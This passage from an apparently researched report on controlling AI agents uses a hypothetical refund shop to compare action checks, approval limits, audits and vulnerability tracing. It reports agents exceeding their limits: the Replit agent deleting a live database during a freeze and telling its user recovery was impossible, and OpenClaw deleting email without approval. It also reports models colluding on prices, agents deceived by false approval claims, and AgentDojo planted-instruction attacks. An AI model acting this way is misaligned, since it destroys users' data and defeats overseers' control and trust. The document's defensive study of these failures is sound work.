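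The number of broken agreements is an odd measure of misconduct here, because some were agreements to fix prices, and customers would have been worse off if the models had kept them. The collusion is a more serious finding than the broken agreements, and a company that checked only how its agent treated customers would have missed it.

### Real fraudsters, helpful staff and unwritten rules

Unlike a simulated customer, which follows a script and has nothing to gain, a fraudster can spend days trying different stories, open new accounts and share whatever works. The subtitle of *Lost in Simulation* calls simulated users "unreliable proxies" for people even in ordinary conversations. Some researchers have built tests with hostile customers, such as CRAFT, which *PolicyGuide* mentions, but these can include only the tricks their designers thought of. Anthropic had a similar problem with its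 own staff, who tried to fool Claudius less often as the novelty wore off. The company then gave control of Claudius to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found ways to get free goods.

Simulations can also make agents look more dangerous than they would be in a business where people watch them. In Project Vend, the agents Claudius and Cash were about to agree to a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. An employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. Claudius also could not pay suppliers itself, so a person saw each purchase before it happened. But catching the onion contract depended on someone knowing an obscure law and reading the conversation in time, which is less likely when an agent makes 2,000 decisions a day.

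The onion contract broke a rule that nobody had given the agents. A benchmark can hardly test for such rules, because its designers have to write down the right answer before they can score anything. Shi and colleagues made sure that every fact in their tasks was either in the records or known to the client, and they acknowledge that this is not guaranteed in real companies. If the refund shop stopped refunding gift cards last spring but never recorded the change, a test built from its files will count a gift card refund as correct.

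## Tests of checks placed on an agent's actions

An action check stops some of an agent's mistakes from costing the shop money, because the refund tool runs only after a separate program has examined the request. The check doesn't make the agent better at following rules.

### How a check handles a refund

Suppose a customer claims that a manager has approved a $350 refund, and the agent acts on the claim by proposing a call to the refund tool with an order number, an amount and a card. The check intercepts the call. It takes the customer's identity from the login and the order details from the shop's own database, not from anything the agent has written. It then applies its rules in a fixed sequence and allows the refund, blocks it, or holds it for a person. Finally, it records the request, the facts it used and the result in a log that the agent can't change. If it blocks the refund, it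 also gives the agent the reason, so the agent can propose something else.

With the gaps from the earlier examples closed, the shop's rules could read:

```
check(order_number, amount, card):
    order = shop_records(order_number)
    if order.customer != logged_in_customer: block
    if amount <= 0: block
    if card != order.original_card: block
    if order.committed + amount > order.paid: block
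    if order.committed + amount > 200: hold
    if customer.committed_today + amount > 200: hold
    otherwise: allow
```

`committed` means money already refunded plus requests still waiting for approval or payment. The ownership rule blocks Ana's request for order 10483, and the next rule blocks her request for a refund of −$100. Her second request for $200 on the $600 order now goes to a person. The $350 refund request does too, because the shop's records contain no manager's approval.

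Some of these rules depend on the results of the agent's earlier actions. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A check that only lists the permitted tools has to let the agent send money to anyone. A check that also records earlier results can require the agent to look up last week's transactions first, then allow a payment only if the recipient and amount match a sender and amount in those transactions.

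### Approval thresholds and cumulative limits

If the shop makes 2,000 refunds a day and 4% exceed $200, a person has to approve 80, which takes four hours at three minutes each. If 1% exceed $400, raising the threshold to $400 would leave 20 approvals, and the approver could spend 12 minutes on each in the same four hours. But nobody would review the 60 refunds between $200 and $400.

A threshold for single refunds is also easy to get around. Eleven refunds of $190 on different orders would each pass, yet they total $2,090. The last rule in the check holds the second refund for approval because it would bring the customer's total for the day to $380. This rule gives the approver more work, since honest customers sometimes return several things at once.

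*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. Three $90 purchases each meet the first limit but together exceed the second. In another of the paper's invented cases, an insurer's system compares a customer's past losses of $210,000 with a limit of $250,000 and approves an automatic quote. A document then arrives with a further $75,000 claim, but the system does not repeat the comparison. The shop has the same problem if it checks a refund when the agent proposes it but pays the next day, so it should check again just before paying.

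Spending limits need to count pending requests as well as completed payments. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, includes pending requests in its daily, weekly and monthly totals. *APEX* (2026), a system for agents that buy access to online services, counts only completed payments, so abandoned requests don't use up the allowance. But several requests that arrive together could then all pass before any of them counts, unless the software handles them one at a time.

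A daily cap limits losses whatever the agent does, but it may be too high to prevent large ones. If refunds average $60, the shop pays out $120,000 on a normal day, and a cap of $150,000 would let an attacker take $30,000. The limit of $200 per customer is tighter, though someone with 50 accounts could collect $10,000 before anyone reviewed the refunds. Caps also block honest requests. In the *APEX* experiments, the spending policy reduced total spending by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded because the system blocked those that exceeded the budget.

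### Coded rules on customer-service tasks

Researchers have tested such checks on τ²-bench, the benchmark with simulated customers and a written policy. Its airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids, so only the agent's judgement enforces the policy.

Three studies produced the rules in different ways. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used four short handwritten checks. One of them reads the database to see whether a reservation qualifies for cancellation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) translated the airline and retail policies into a logic language whose rules can refer to earlier events, such as the reason a customer gave for cancelling. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a small language model to turn the policy into candidate rules, which an ordinary program then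 repaired, merged or rejected, leaving 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the retailer. In all three studies, the agent also had the policy in its instructions. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Study | Agent | Airline, no check | Airline, with check | Retail, no check | Retail, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 29.6 | 42.0 | – | – |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 61.2 | 71.6 | – | – |
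| Palumbo and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 63.0 | 77.5 | 82.9 | 86.0 |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5 | 86.0 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5 | 81.0 | 87.5 | 87.3 |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma, 26B version | 39.2 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 50.2 |

Most agents solved more of the airline tasks with the check than without it. A forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong final state, which fails the task, so blocking it gives the agent another chance to succeed. A check adds little on the retail tasks, and Reddy and colleagues think this is because the retail tools already refuse many forbidden changes.

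The check worked especially well when a customer lied about the facts to get a cancellation. The agents handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 runs with the check and in at most 1 of 16 without it. But blocking an action doesn't guarantee a good outcome. On another task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five times.

Yu and colleagues also counted how often the agent broke the policy, using a separate set of hand-written rules so that the check wasn't used to evaluate itself. With the check, the share of the agent's changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for airline records and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail records. The airline agent made a third as many changes with the check, so part of the improvement came from making fewer changes, although it solved no fewer tasks.

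The most common violation was changing a record without the customer's explicit consent. How common it was depends on whether one "yes" covers a single change or everything the agent has just proposed. If it covers everything, the airline figure without the check drops from 66.3% to 36.8%. The shop's $200 limit is similarly ambiguous, and a check enforces whichever reading its author chose.

Of the 40 retail violations that got past the check, 21 involved two rules that the model had never extracted from the policy. One of these rules limits which card or account can receive a refund. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a case where a check enforced such a rule. An agent tried to refund a purchase to a customer's Mastercard, but the check blocked the refund because the customer had paid with a gift card. The agent explained the reason, and the customer reluctantly accepted $989.70 on the gift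 card.

### Checks against planted instructions

Other tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the bank records, messages and web pages an agent reads. The attacker might want the agent to send money to an unknown account.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that limits an agent to the actions that the user's request calls for. A language model reads the request and writes a list of permitted calls, and a program blocks all others. The model may propose changes to the list as the agent learns more. A mathematical solver then checks whether each change would permit anything new. Changes that would do so need approval, and the rest take effect at once. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, so a person could plausibly review them.

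According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL uses one model that sees only the user's request and writes the plan, and another that reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools. A program between them tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it before every call. *Open Challenges* describes CaMeL's performance on ordinary tasks as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Yu and colleagues cite a fall from 84% to 77% in CaMeL's main test, and falls of between 3 and 32 percentage points across six model configurations.

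The table compares systems that have published figures for both attacks and ordinary work. Each pair of percentages gives the result without the check, then with it.

| Check | Who wrote the rules | Tasks and agent | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, for each request | All four AgentDojo settings, GPT-4o | 39.9 → 1.0 | Little change |
| Palumbo and colleagues | The researchers | All four settings, GPT-4o | 25.2 → 0.8 | 79.0 → 57.3 |
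| Progent, run by Yu and colleagues | A model, for each request | Banking only, Gemma | 46.5 → 5.6 | 79.2 → 62.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | A model, from a policy the researchers wrote | Banking only, Gemma | 46.5 → 0.0 | 79.2 → 70.8 |

In Yu and colleagues' run, most of the attacks that got past Progent occurred when the user made a request such as paying a bill "like last month". The user hadn't named an account, so a list based on the request couldn't identify the correct recipient. The fixed rule Yu and colleagues used allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or already paid. It stopped these attacks but also blocked payment of a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only on the bill.

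In the other AgentDojo settings, the check reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by 5 to 76 percentage points. Much of this loss comes from the same conflict, because an agent that has to act on what it reads looks much like one that obeys an attacker. The shop's refunds mostly avoid this problem because the order number and the original card are already in its records.

These comparisons favour the systems' developers. Yu and colleagues tested a competitor against their own product, and wrote the banking policy themselves because AgentDojo has none. They also revised the policy after seeing it block legitimate tasks. The τ²-bench policies came from the benchmark, so those results are better evidence that a check can enforce rules someone else wrote.

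### A second model as the check

Coded rules can't detect whether a photograph shows a cracked lamp, and they can't easily detect whether a reply such as "fine, whatever" counts as consent. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a second model for such checks. Before each change to a record, the second model reads the policy, a checklist and the whole conversation, then either allows the change or reports what is missing to the agent. Kang and colleagues found 43 requirements in the airline policy, 29 of which depended on the conversation or on what the agent had looked up earlier.

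The paper compares this with ToolGuard, a set of coded rules that have no access to the conversation. The table gives the percentage of 50 airline tasks that each agent solved in all four trials.

| Agent | No check | Coded rules | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 58 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 | 60 |

The coded rules made two of the agents perform worse by blocking too many legitimate changes. On the 26 tasks that required Sonnet 4.6 to make a change, the number it solved every time fell from 13 to 5. The second model also needed to see the conversation, and when Kang and colleagues hid it, none of the 104 trials that required a change succeeded.

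Coded rules can also use the conversation, so the comparison doesn't show that models make better checks than code in general. Yu and colleagues tested rules that do this against their own version of PolicyGuard and found no significant difference in the tasks solved. But the second model made each conversation take 74% longer on average, and a smaller model in its place did much worse than the coded rules.

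A second model used as a checker can also be misled. In tests by Kang and colleagues, simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request. The share of forbidden requests that the GPT-5.4 agent and its checker handled correctly in all four trials fell from 100% to 87.5%, still above the 75% without a checker. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5, with the policy in its instructions, carried out forbidden actions in about 15% of the situations designed to provoke them. A model trained to guard against such actions reduced this to about 8%, which is still far too high for payments.

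Models also get simple facts wrong. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 of the agents' actions and compared its verdicts with those of their hand-written rules. The model and the rules disagreed on 77, and the records showed that the model was wrong in 30 of these. Four times, for example, it decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline, a comparison that a program gets right whenever the records are correct.

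The shop can use each method for what it does well. Code can enforce the amounts, the card and the ownership of the order, and a second model can compare the customer's story with the photograph. If the second model can hold a refund but can't release one that the code has blocked, its mistakes may delay refunds but don't remove any protection. It will still sometimes pass a false claim, and it may miss whatever the agent missed if both run on the same model.

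### Least privilege, separation of duties and reversible actions

Several methods that businesses developed to control clerks and computer accounts also apply to AI agents. One is least privilege, which gives an agent only the powers its job requires. The shop's refund tool, for example, doesn't need to accept a card number. If it always looks up the original card, the agent can't choose another, and the rule about cards becomes unnecessary.

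*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested what happens when a tool lets an agent do more than its role permits. An employee asked a support agent for an immediate $1,200 refund, although the support role's limit was $500. In one version of the system, the refund tool had no limit of its own, and the agent issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. In the version that enforced the limit, no refund exceeded $500.

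Separation of duties means nobody can both propose and approve the same payment. In *Concordat* (2026), a framework for building agents, a model can request an approval, but only an approver chosen by the application can grant it. The shop's agent would be able to send refunds to the queue but not mark them as approved. The person in charge of the queue shouldn't be able to change the rules alone either. This matters a great deal in *AESP*, where any one of the agent's policies can permit an action, so a single careless policy can override all the strict ones. *AESP* therefore requires a person to authorise any change that gives an agent more freedom.

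Palumbo and colleagues tested an approval requirement in a system of several agents that looks for side effects of medicines. Agents had to get a supervisor's approval before reading official drug labels. In 15 trials without enforcement, they read the labels 40 times without approval. Enforcing the requirement prevented this entirely, and the system still answered every question correctly. The trials did not test whether the supervisor would have turned down a bad request. *SOCpilot* (2026), a test of models that plan responses to cyberattacks, found that every policy violation involved a step that needed approval. Fixed rules removed nearly all of the violations.

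Reversible actions give people time to correct a mistake. The shop could wait a day before sending the money, or offer store credit that it can cancel until the customer spends it. A one-day delay would let it cancel the 20 or so wrong refunds that a 1% error rate produces each day, but only if someone notices them in time.

### Auditing a sample

The approver sees 80 refunds a day, while the other 1,920 go out without anyone looking at them. The shop can audit these by reading a random sample. If a share *e* of the refunds are wrong, each one in the sample is right with probability 1 − *e*, and the chance of finding at least one error among *n* refunds is:

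1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If 1% of refunds contain an error, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the auditor finds no errors in the sample, the true rate is probably below 1%. Checking 300 refunds at three minutes each takes 15 hours. At an error rate of 0.1%, the auditor would need to check about 3,000 refunds to have the same chance of finding an error.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor misses half of them, the shop needs to sample about 600 refunds instead of 300. Some errors can't be detected from a single refund. If one customer received eleven refunds of $190 in a day, a sample of 300 from that day's 2,000 refunds would have about an 83% chance of including at least one of them, but it would look fine by itself. The auditor would have to see the customer's other refunds, or the shop could sample customers instead of refunds.

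Even a small audit can change a result. Yu and colleagues audited a sample of 160 actions, including 50 retail actions that their hand-written rules had passed. Three of these 50 were violations, including a refund to the wrong card. After they added two rules and recounted, the violation rate with the check in place rose from 3.3% to the 6.9% given above.

The shop should also sample blocked requests, because customers whose refunds it wrongly refuses may simply leave. Reddy and colleagues compared each block with the correct solution to the task. Their cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked something, but their baggage check was right only 2 times out of 42. Someone who looked only at the overall success rate, which rose, would not have noticed that one of the four checks was almost always wrong when it blocked something.

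### Permitted mistakes and wrong records

A rule that forbids one class of actions doesn't prevent bad decisions among the actions it permits. In the test with the $500 limit, the agent made nine partial refunds that were within the limit when it should have passed the request to someone with more authority. Yu and colleagues found the same weakness in their banking test. The check stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent money to somebody the user had paid before, which the rule allowed. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, such payments came to $41,250.

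The check at the shop would likewise approve $60 for a lamp that was never broken. It also can't catch the agent refusing an honest claim, because a refusal involves no call to the refund tool. The check doesn't cover what the agent writes either, so the agent may give Ana a stranger's address, or promise her a refund it can't make, without taking any action that the check would examine. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their system. In Palumbo and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the attacks that still succeeded with the check in place worked through the agent's final reply.

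A check also depends on the accuracy of the records it reads. If the warehouse marks the wrong order as returned, the refund passes every rule. The problem is worse when an agent writes those records. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that sends any application with three or more irregularities to a senior person. One application starts with four. An automated process corrects an address, then removes a duplicate, then dismisses a difference in floor area as too small to matter. Each step is defensible, but the final rule counts only one irregularity, so the application skips senior review. At the shop, an agent that can mark a lamp as "returned damaged" can create the evidence for its own refund. The check should rely on the warehouse's scan instead.

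### The check needs review too

An action check is a program, so it can contain the same kinds of mistake as the code it protects. An early version of *Concordat* let an agent increase its own budget by passing a negative amount to another agent. This is nearly the same flaw as Ana's refund of −$100. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL for writing its plans in a restricted form of Python, because features of the language make it hard to prove where data can flow.

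Rules that a model extracts from a policy need particular care because some can't work. One rule in Yu and colleagues' retail test required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have used any tool. When the researchers turned off all their automatic corrections, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't work.

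Another rule, for a telephone company, had valid parts but prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the policy allows them. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations. In those that had ended well, the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests. The shop could replay last month's refunds in the same way before it turns on a new rule.

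Someone also has to decide what happens when the check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the action go ahead, so that a bug in the check wouldn't block legitimate work. That may suit a benchmark, but at the shop anyone who found an input that crashes the check could get a refund unchecked. Holding the refund for a person to approve would be safer, though a crash on a busy day could put all 2,000 refunds in the approver's queue, which at three minutes each is 100 hours of work.

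## Published vulnerabilities and incidents

When someone finds a flaw in published software, the maintainers or a vulnerability database usually publish a security advisory that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. Many advisories have a CVE identifier. Advisories cover flaws that got past whatever checks the project had, but they rarely indicate whether a person or an AI system wrote the faulty code.

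### Tracing a flaw back to an AI tool

Researchers at Georgia Tech started Vibe Security Radar in May 2025 to find that out. The Radar works backwards from the advisory. Suppose the shop's software were public and an advisory described an SQL injection flaw in the order search. The Radar would first look for the commit that fixed the flaw. A commit is a recorded change to a code base, with an author, a date and a message. Here, the fix would be the commit that replaced the line that pasted Ana's text into the command.

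The Radar then uses git blame, which shows the commit that last changed each line, to find the commit that added the faulty line. It searches that commit for traces of any of 40 AI coding tools, such as a bot's email address or a line in the commit message that names the tool as co-author. If it finds one, a language model analyzes the fix to identify what caused the flaw, then assesses whether the AI-marked commit introduced it. This last step is meant to exclude commits that only touched the same file.

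The flaw behind Ana's trick with the order number would be harder to trace. The fix adds a missing check on who owns the order, and git blame only shows who last changed existing lines. A tracing tool would have to rely on the neighbouring lines, which may come from a different commit. The Radar's results could therefore underrepresent missing checks.

### What the monthly counts measure

The Radar attributed 6 vulnerabilities to AI-written code in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in the first 20 days of March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* adds about 18 cases from 2025, for a total of 74, including 14 of critical severity and 25 of high severity.

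The latest count is 78, from the dashboard of Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, which covers the period up to 24 March 2026. Panorama's *Vibe Coding*, written after mid-July, gives the same number and end date. So the count stopped rising because the published coverage stopped, and it is not evidence about the months since.

These counts are probably too low. The Radar misses AI-written code whose commit carries no trace of the tool, and it can't examine closed-source software or flaws without a public fix. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it scanned had a fix it could use. A few of the 78 cases may be wrong, since git blame and the language model both make mistakes, but the Radar has probably missed far more cases than it has wrongly included.

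The Radar can miss many cases in a project like OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. Hanqing Zhao, the Radar's founder, told Infosecurity Magazine that OpenClaw had over 300 advisories and relied heavily on vibe coding. His team could confirm only about 20 cases because OpenClaw's developers had removed most traces of the AI tools.

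Zhao estimates from projects like this that the true number is five to ten times what the Radar detects, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. If AI wrote all of OpenClaw's flaws, the Radar found one in 15 of them, but OpenClaw isn't typical because its authors stripped out the traces of AI use. The estimate is an informed guess that nobody has checked against a set of projects where the author of every line is known.

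The Radar's count also can't show how often AI-written code is vulnerable. That would require knowing how much AI-written code is in use and being as likely to recognise its flaws as those in human-written code. Zhao makes this point in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, yet the Radar linked AI to only 74 of some 50,000 vulnerabilities, or about 0.15%. Those figures would imply that AI-written code is far safer than human-written code, which Zhao doesn't find credible. He attributes the low count to "detection blind spots". Delay may be another reason, because many advisories concern code that people wrote years before coding agents existed.

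The rise from 6 to 35 does not show that AI-written code became more dangerous, because more of it was in use and people were finding more flaws of every kind. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) counted at most 422 reviewed advisories a month on GitHub in 2025, but between 1,366 and 1,704 a month from March to July 2026. Epoch AI reports that notable organisations published about 2,500 CVEs of high or critical severity in July 2026, about five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model. If AI tools help to find more flaws, the records will include more AI-written flaws even if the code stays the same.

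### Why tools that sign their work look worse

Of the 35 cases in March, The Register attributes 27 to Claude Code, 4 to GitHub Copilot, 2 to Devin and 1 each to Aether and Cursor. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code comes up so often mostly because it "always leaves a signature", while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace.

Suppose two tools each introduce 100 flaws, but one signs 90% of its commits and the other signs 5%. The Radar could find at most 90 flaws from the first tool and 5 from the second, so the first would look 18 times as dangerous. A company that used this ranking to choose a tool would pick the one whose work is harder to trace, which would also make its own investigations harder after an incident.

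### Generic and business-logic flaws in a sample

The dashboard copy lists the ten most recent cases with short descriptions, which are enough to sort the cases roughly by this report's broad definition of business logic.

| Program | Flaw | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| MyTube | Someone who isn't logged in can become an administrator by registering a passkey | Business logic |
| OpenClaw, with the chat app Feishu | Accepts a display name in place of a permitted user's ID | Business logic |
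| OpenClaw, with Synology's chat app | Lets any sender in when the list of permitted users is empty | Business logic |
| OpenClaw (three cases) | Writes files outside the permitted folder (two cases); fetches internal addresses for an attacker | Generic |
| Anchorr | Cross-site scripting that exposes all the program's secrets | Generic |
| qui | Trusts requests from any website | Generic |
| PDFME | A small compressed file expands until memory runs out | Generic |
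| wolfSSL | Physical tampering with the chip can expose keys | Generic |

Three of the ten are business-logic flaws, close to the 34% estimated above from the live applications that Deng and colleagues audited. But the ten are the most recent cases, not a random sample, and half come from OpenClaw. All three flaws concern authorization, so under OWASP's narrower definition the sample would probably contain no business-logic flaws.

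The Synology case resembles the shop's trouble with its $200 limit. An empty list of permitted users could mean that nobody is allowed in or that everybody is, and the AI-written code let everybody in. A stranger could then give orders to somebody else's AI agent and trigger its tools.

None of the ten broke a rule as specific as the $200 limit, but this is weak evidence that such flaws are rare, because the public record is biased towards flaws that outsiders can recognise. Outsiders seldom know such specific rules. The refund function is also closed-source, and companies seldom publish advisories when they repair their own websites.

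### AI tools in the fixes

AI tools also help repair vulnerabilities. Segal and colleagues collected 35,774 GitHub-reviewed advisories and searched the history of 7,643 code bases for traces of coding agents. They kept only the traces on commits that the advisories cited, since an agent that worked elsewhere in a project may not have contributed to the fix.

This left 498 advisories. After checking the traces by hand, the researchers removed 29 in which the supposed agent Devin was one of two human programmers with that first name. Of the remaining 469, 448 cited a commit that credited an AI tool. The other 21 cited commits that only added instructions or settings for an AI tool, which doesn't show that an agent took part in the repair.

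The share of advisories with such traces rose from 1.0% in 2025 to between 6.4% and 9.9% a month from July to September 2026. Claude appeared most often, in 306 of the 448 (68%), probably because it tends to sign its commits. Signing also puts it at the top of the Radar's list of flaws, so neither list is a good guide to whether Claude writes safer code than its competitors.

The researchers compared these advisories with others from the same months. Similar shares were of high or critical severity (53.1% of these advisories and 50.3% of the others) and concerned incorrect authorisation (6.8% and 6.0%). But 11.1% of these advisories concerned server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests, compared with 5.4% of the others. Wu and colleagues found that models almost never prevented this flaw when writing new code. Models may still be able to repair it once somebody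 has described it, though the higher share may only reflect which projects use agents.

The study can't show whether the repairs were good, because it didn't test them and a cited commit may be a test or a related change instead of the repair. It also doesn't identify who introduced the flaw.

GitHub's review times for security advisories show what happens when a review team gets more work. GitHub checks each advisory before sending automatic alerts to users of the affected software. Between July 2022 and August 2025, it reviewed 69.9% of advisories from projects on its own site within a day. For the comparison group, mostly from 2026, the figure was 21.2%, and the median wait rose from 0.4 to 6.0 days. From May 2026, reviews fell steadily further behind. Advisories with traces of AI waited about as long as the rest. The delay fits the argument that reviewers' time is limited, although these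 were reviews of notices rather than code.

### Deleted data

Vulnerabilities are openings that an attacker might use. The incidents below are failures that happened during ordinary work, and most of them involved no attack.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs programs for users. On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database despite his freeze on all changes, according to Tom's Hardware. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable" in a post that LatestLY reproduces.

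The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually, while Lemkin wrote that Replit's rollback function "did work". According to NDTV, he also accused the agent of inventing data and reports to cover up bugs, though this accusation rests on his account. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible reason whether or not it is true.

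Code review would not have helped, because the agent changed the live database directly, without a pull request. The freeze existed only as an instruction to the model. Replit responded by separating the development database from the live one, so that the agent could no longer do this kind of damage. It also improved its rollback system and announced a planning-only mode for the agent. The existing backup limited the harm only because Lemkin tried it despite the agent telling him not to bother.

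A few days later, Anuraag Gupta lost files while trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on the user's computer. By Gupta's account, the agent tried to create a folder, didn't detect that the command had failed, and moved his files one by one to the nonexistent folder, so each file overwrote the one before. A program that confirmed the folder existed before allowing the moves could have prevented this, and a backup would have let him restore the files. The engineer Jack Vanlightly discusses both incidents in an essay on recovering from agents' errors.

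### Amazon's outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for almost six hours, and customers couldn't buy anything or see prices. heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* gives the official cause as a faulty software update. Amazon then called its engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the briefing note, which the *Financial Times* obtained, mentioned a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also described safeguards for new uses of AI as "not yet fully established".

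Amazon disputes that AI-written code was to blame. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, the company said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that an engineer caused it by acting on inaccurate information. Both accounts could be partly true, because a change can be "AI-assisted" if a model wrote the code or if a person relied on a model's advice. A reviewer can check the code by reading it, but finding bad advice requires asking where the engineer got the information.

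The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* says that Amazon responded by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. This is the opposite of StrongDM's rule. Senior review could catch errors that only someone with long experience of the system would recognise, but it gives a small group more work. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* notes that Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025. Whether the approvals work depends on how much time the senior engineers get and whether anyone tells them what to look for. The same was true for the reviewers who overlooked a password in a log.

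Reports had also linked AI tools to two outages in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon called the outages "extremely limited" and said one affected a single service in parts of mainland China. It treated the problem as one of access and, according to Tessl, described it as "user error, not AI error". That distinction matters less when choosing a check, because if an engineer has more access than the job requires and lends it to an agent, narrower permissions protect the system from mistakes by either one.

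### An exposed application

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post messages to each other. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said publicly that he hadn't written any of its code. In February 2026, the security company Wiz reported that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. The database held about 1.5 million access tokens for agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages. Moltbook fixed the vulnerability within hours of Wiz's warning.

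Moltbook's pages contained a key to its database. This is normal for the database service it used, as long as the database has rules limiting which records each visitor can see, but Moltbook's had no such rules. This is the same kind of flaw as the missing ownership check in the refund function, on a larger scale. A test that requested a stranger's private message while logged out, and checked that the request was refused, would have found it.

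The exposure is not in dispute, but it is less clear that AI caused it, because people also forget access rules and nobody has shown which instructions the AI received. Still, *VibeGuard* (2026) describes a way of working in which such mistakes are easy to overlook. Developers leave build scripts and deployment settings to the AI along with the application, and when something breaks, they give the AI the error message instead of tracing the problem themselves. This does not catch a missing access rule, because it produces no error message.

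### Agents that exceeded their authority

The most relevant case for the refund shop began in 2022, when Air Canada's support chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees.

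The tribunal received no information about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have used a language model, but the legal point is the same either way. Checking the chatbot's actions would not have helped, because it only made a promise. Air Canada could have run a business-rule test with questions about late applications before customers used the chatbot. It could also have had the chatbot show the policy's text instead of a summary.

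In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described what happened when she let OpenClaw manage her email. She had told the agent to suggest which messages to delete and wait for her approval. It began deleting them anyway, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer. Yue said her inbox was so large that the agent had to summarise its earlier conversation to save space, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox.

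Nobody has independently confirmed that explanation, but it fits the way such agents work, because a rule that exists only in the conversation can be lost from it. If the email tool had blocked deletions without a recorded approval, the agent could have lost the instruction without doing any harm.

### Which check could have stopped each incident

| Incident | What happened | What is disputed or unknown | Check that could have stopped it |
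|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Agent deleted a live database during a freeze | How Lemkin recovered the data; whether the agent hid bugs | Narrower permissions; a backup limited the harm |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Agent overwrote a user's files | The sequence rests on the user's account | Action check; backup |
| AWS, December 2025 | Two limited outages | Whether the AI tools mattered | Narrower permissions, if Amazon's account is right |
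| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | Almost six hours without sales | Whether AI played any part in this outage | Code review, if the update itself was visibly wrong |
| Moltbook, February 2026 | Anyone could read and change the database | Whether AI or its instructions caused the gap | Business-rule test; review of the database settings |
| Air Canada, 2022 | Chatbot promised a refund against policy | Whether it used a language model | Business-rule test of its answers |
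| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Agent deleted email without approval | Why it lost the instruction | Action check; permission only to suggest |

The last column is a judgement made in hindsight, which makes every check look better. It is easy to write a rule against deleting a live database after somebody has lost one. The table also leaves out the useful work that restrictions block, which no incident report records. Taking away an agent's access to live data, for example, would have saved Lemkin's database but also prevented useful work.

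These seven cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they can't show how often agents fail or whether they fail more often than people. Nobody knows how many databases agents handled without trouble in July 2025, and employees also delete databases. The cases also can't show how well any check works, because a deletion that a check stops doesn't make the news. If code review catches most of the faults it's good at catching, few of those faults will be left to cause incidents, and a list like this will make code review look less useful than it is.

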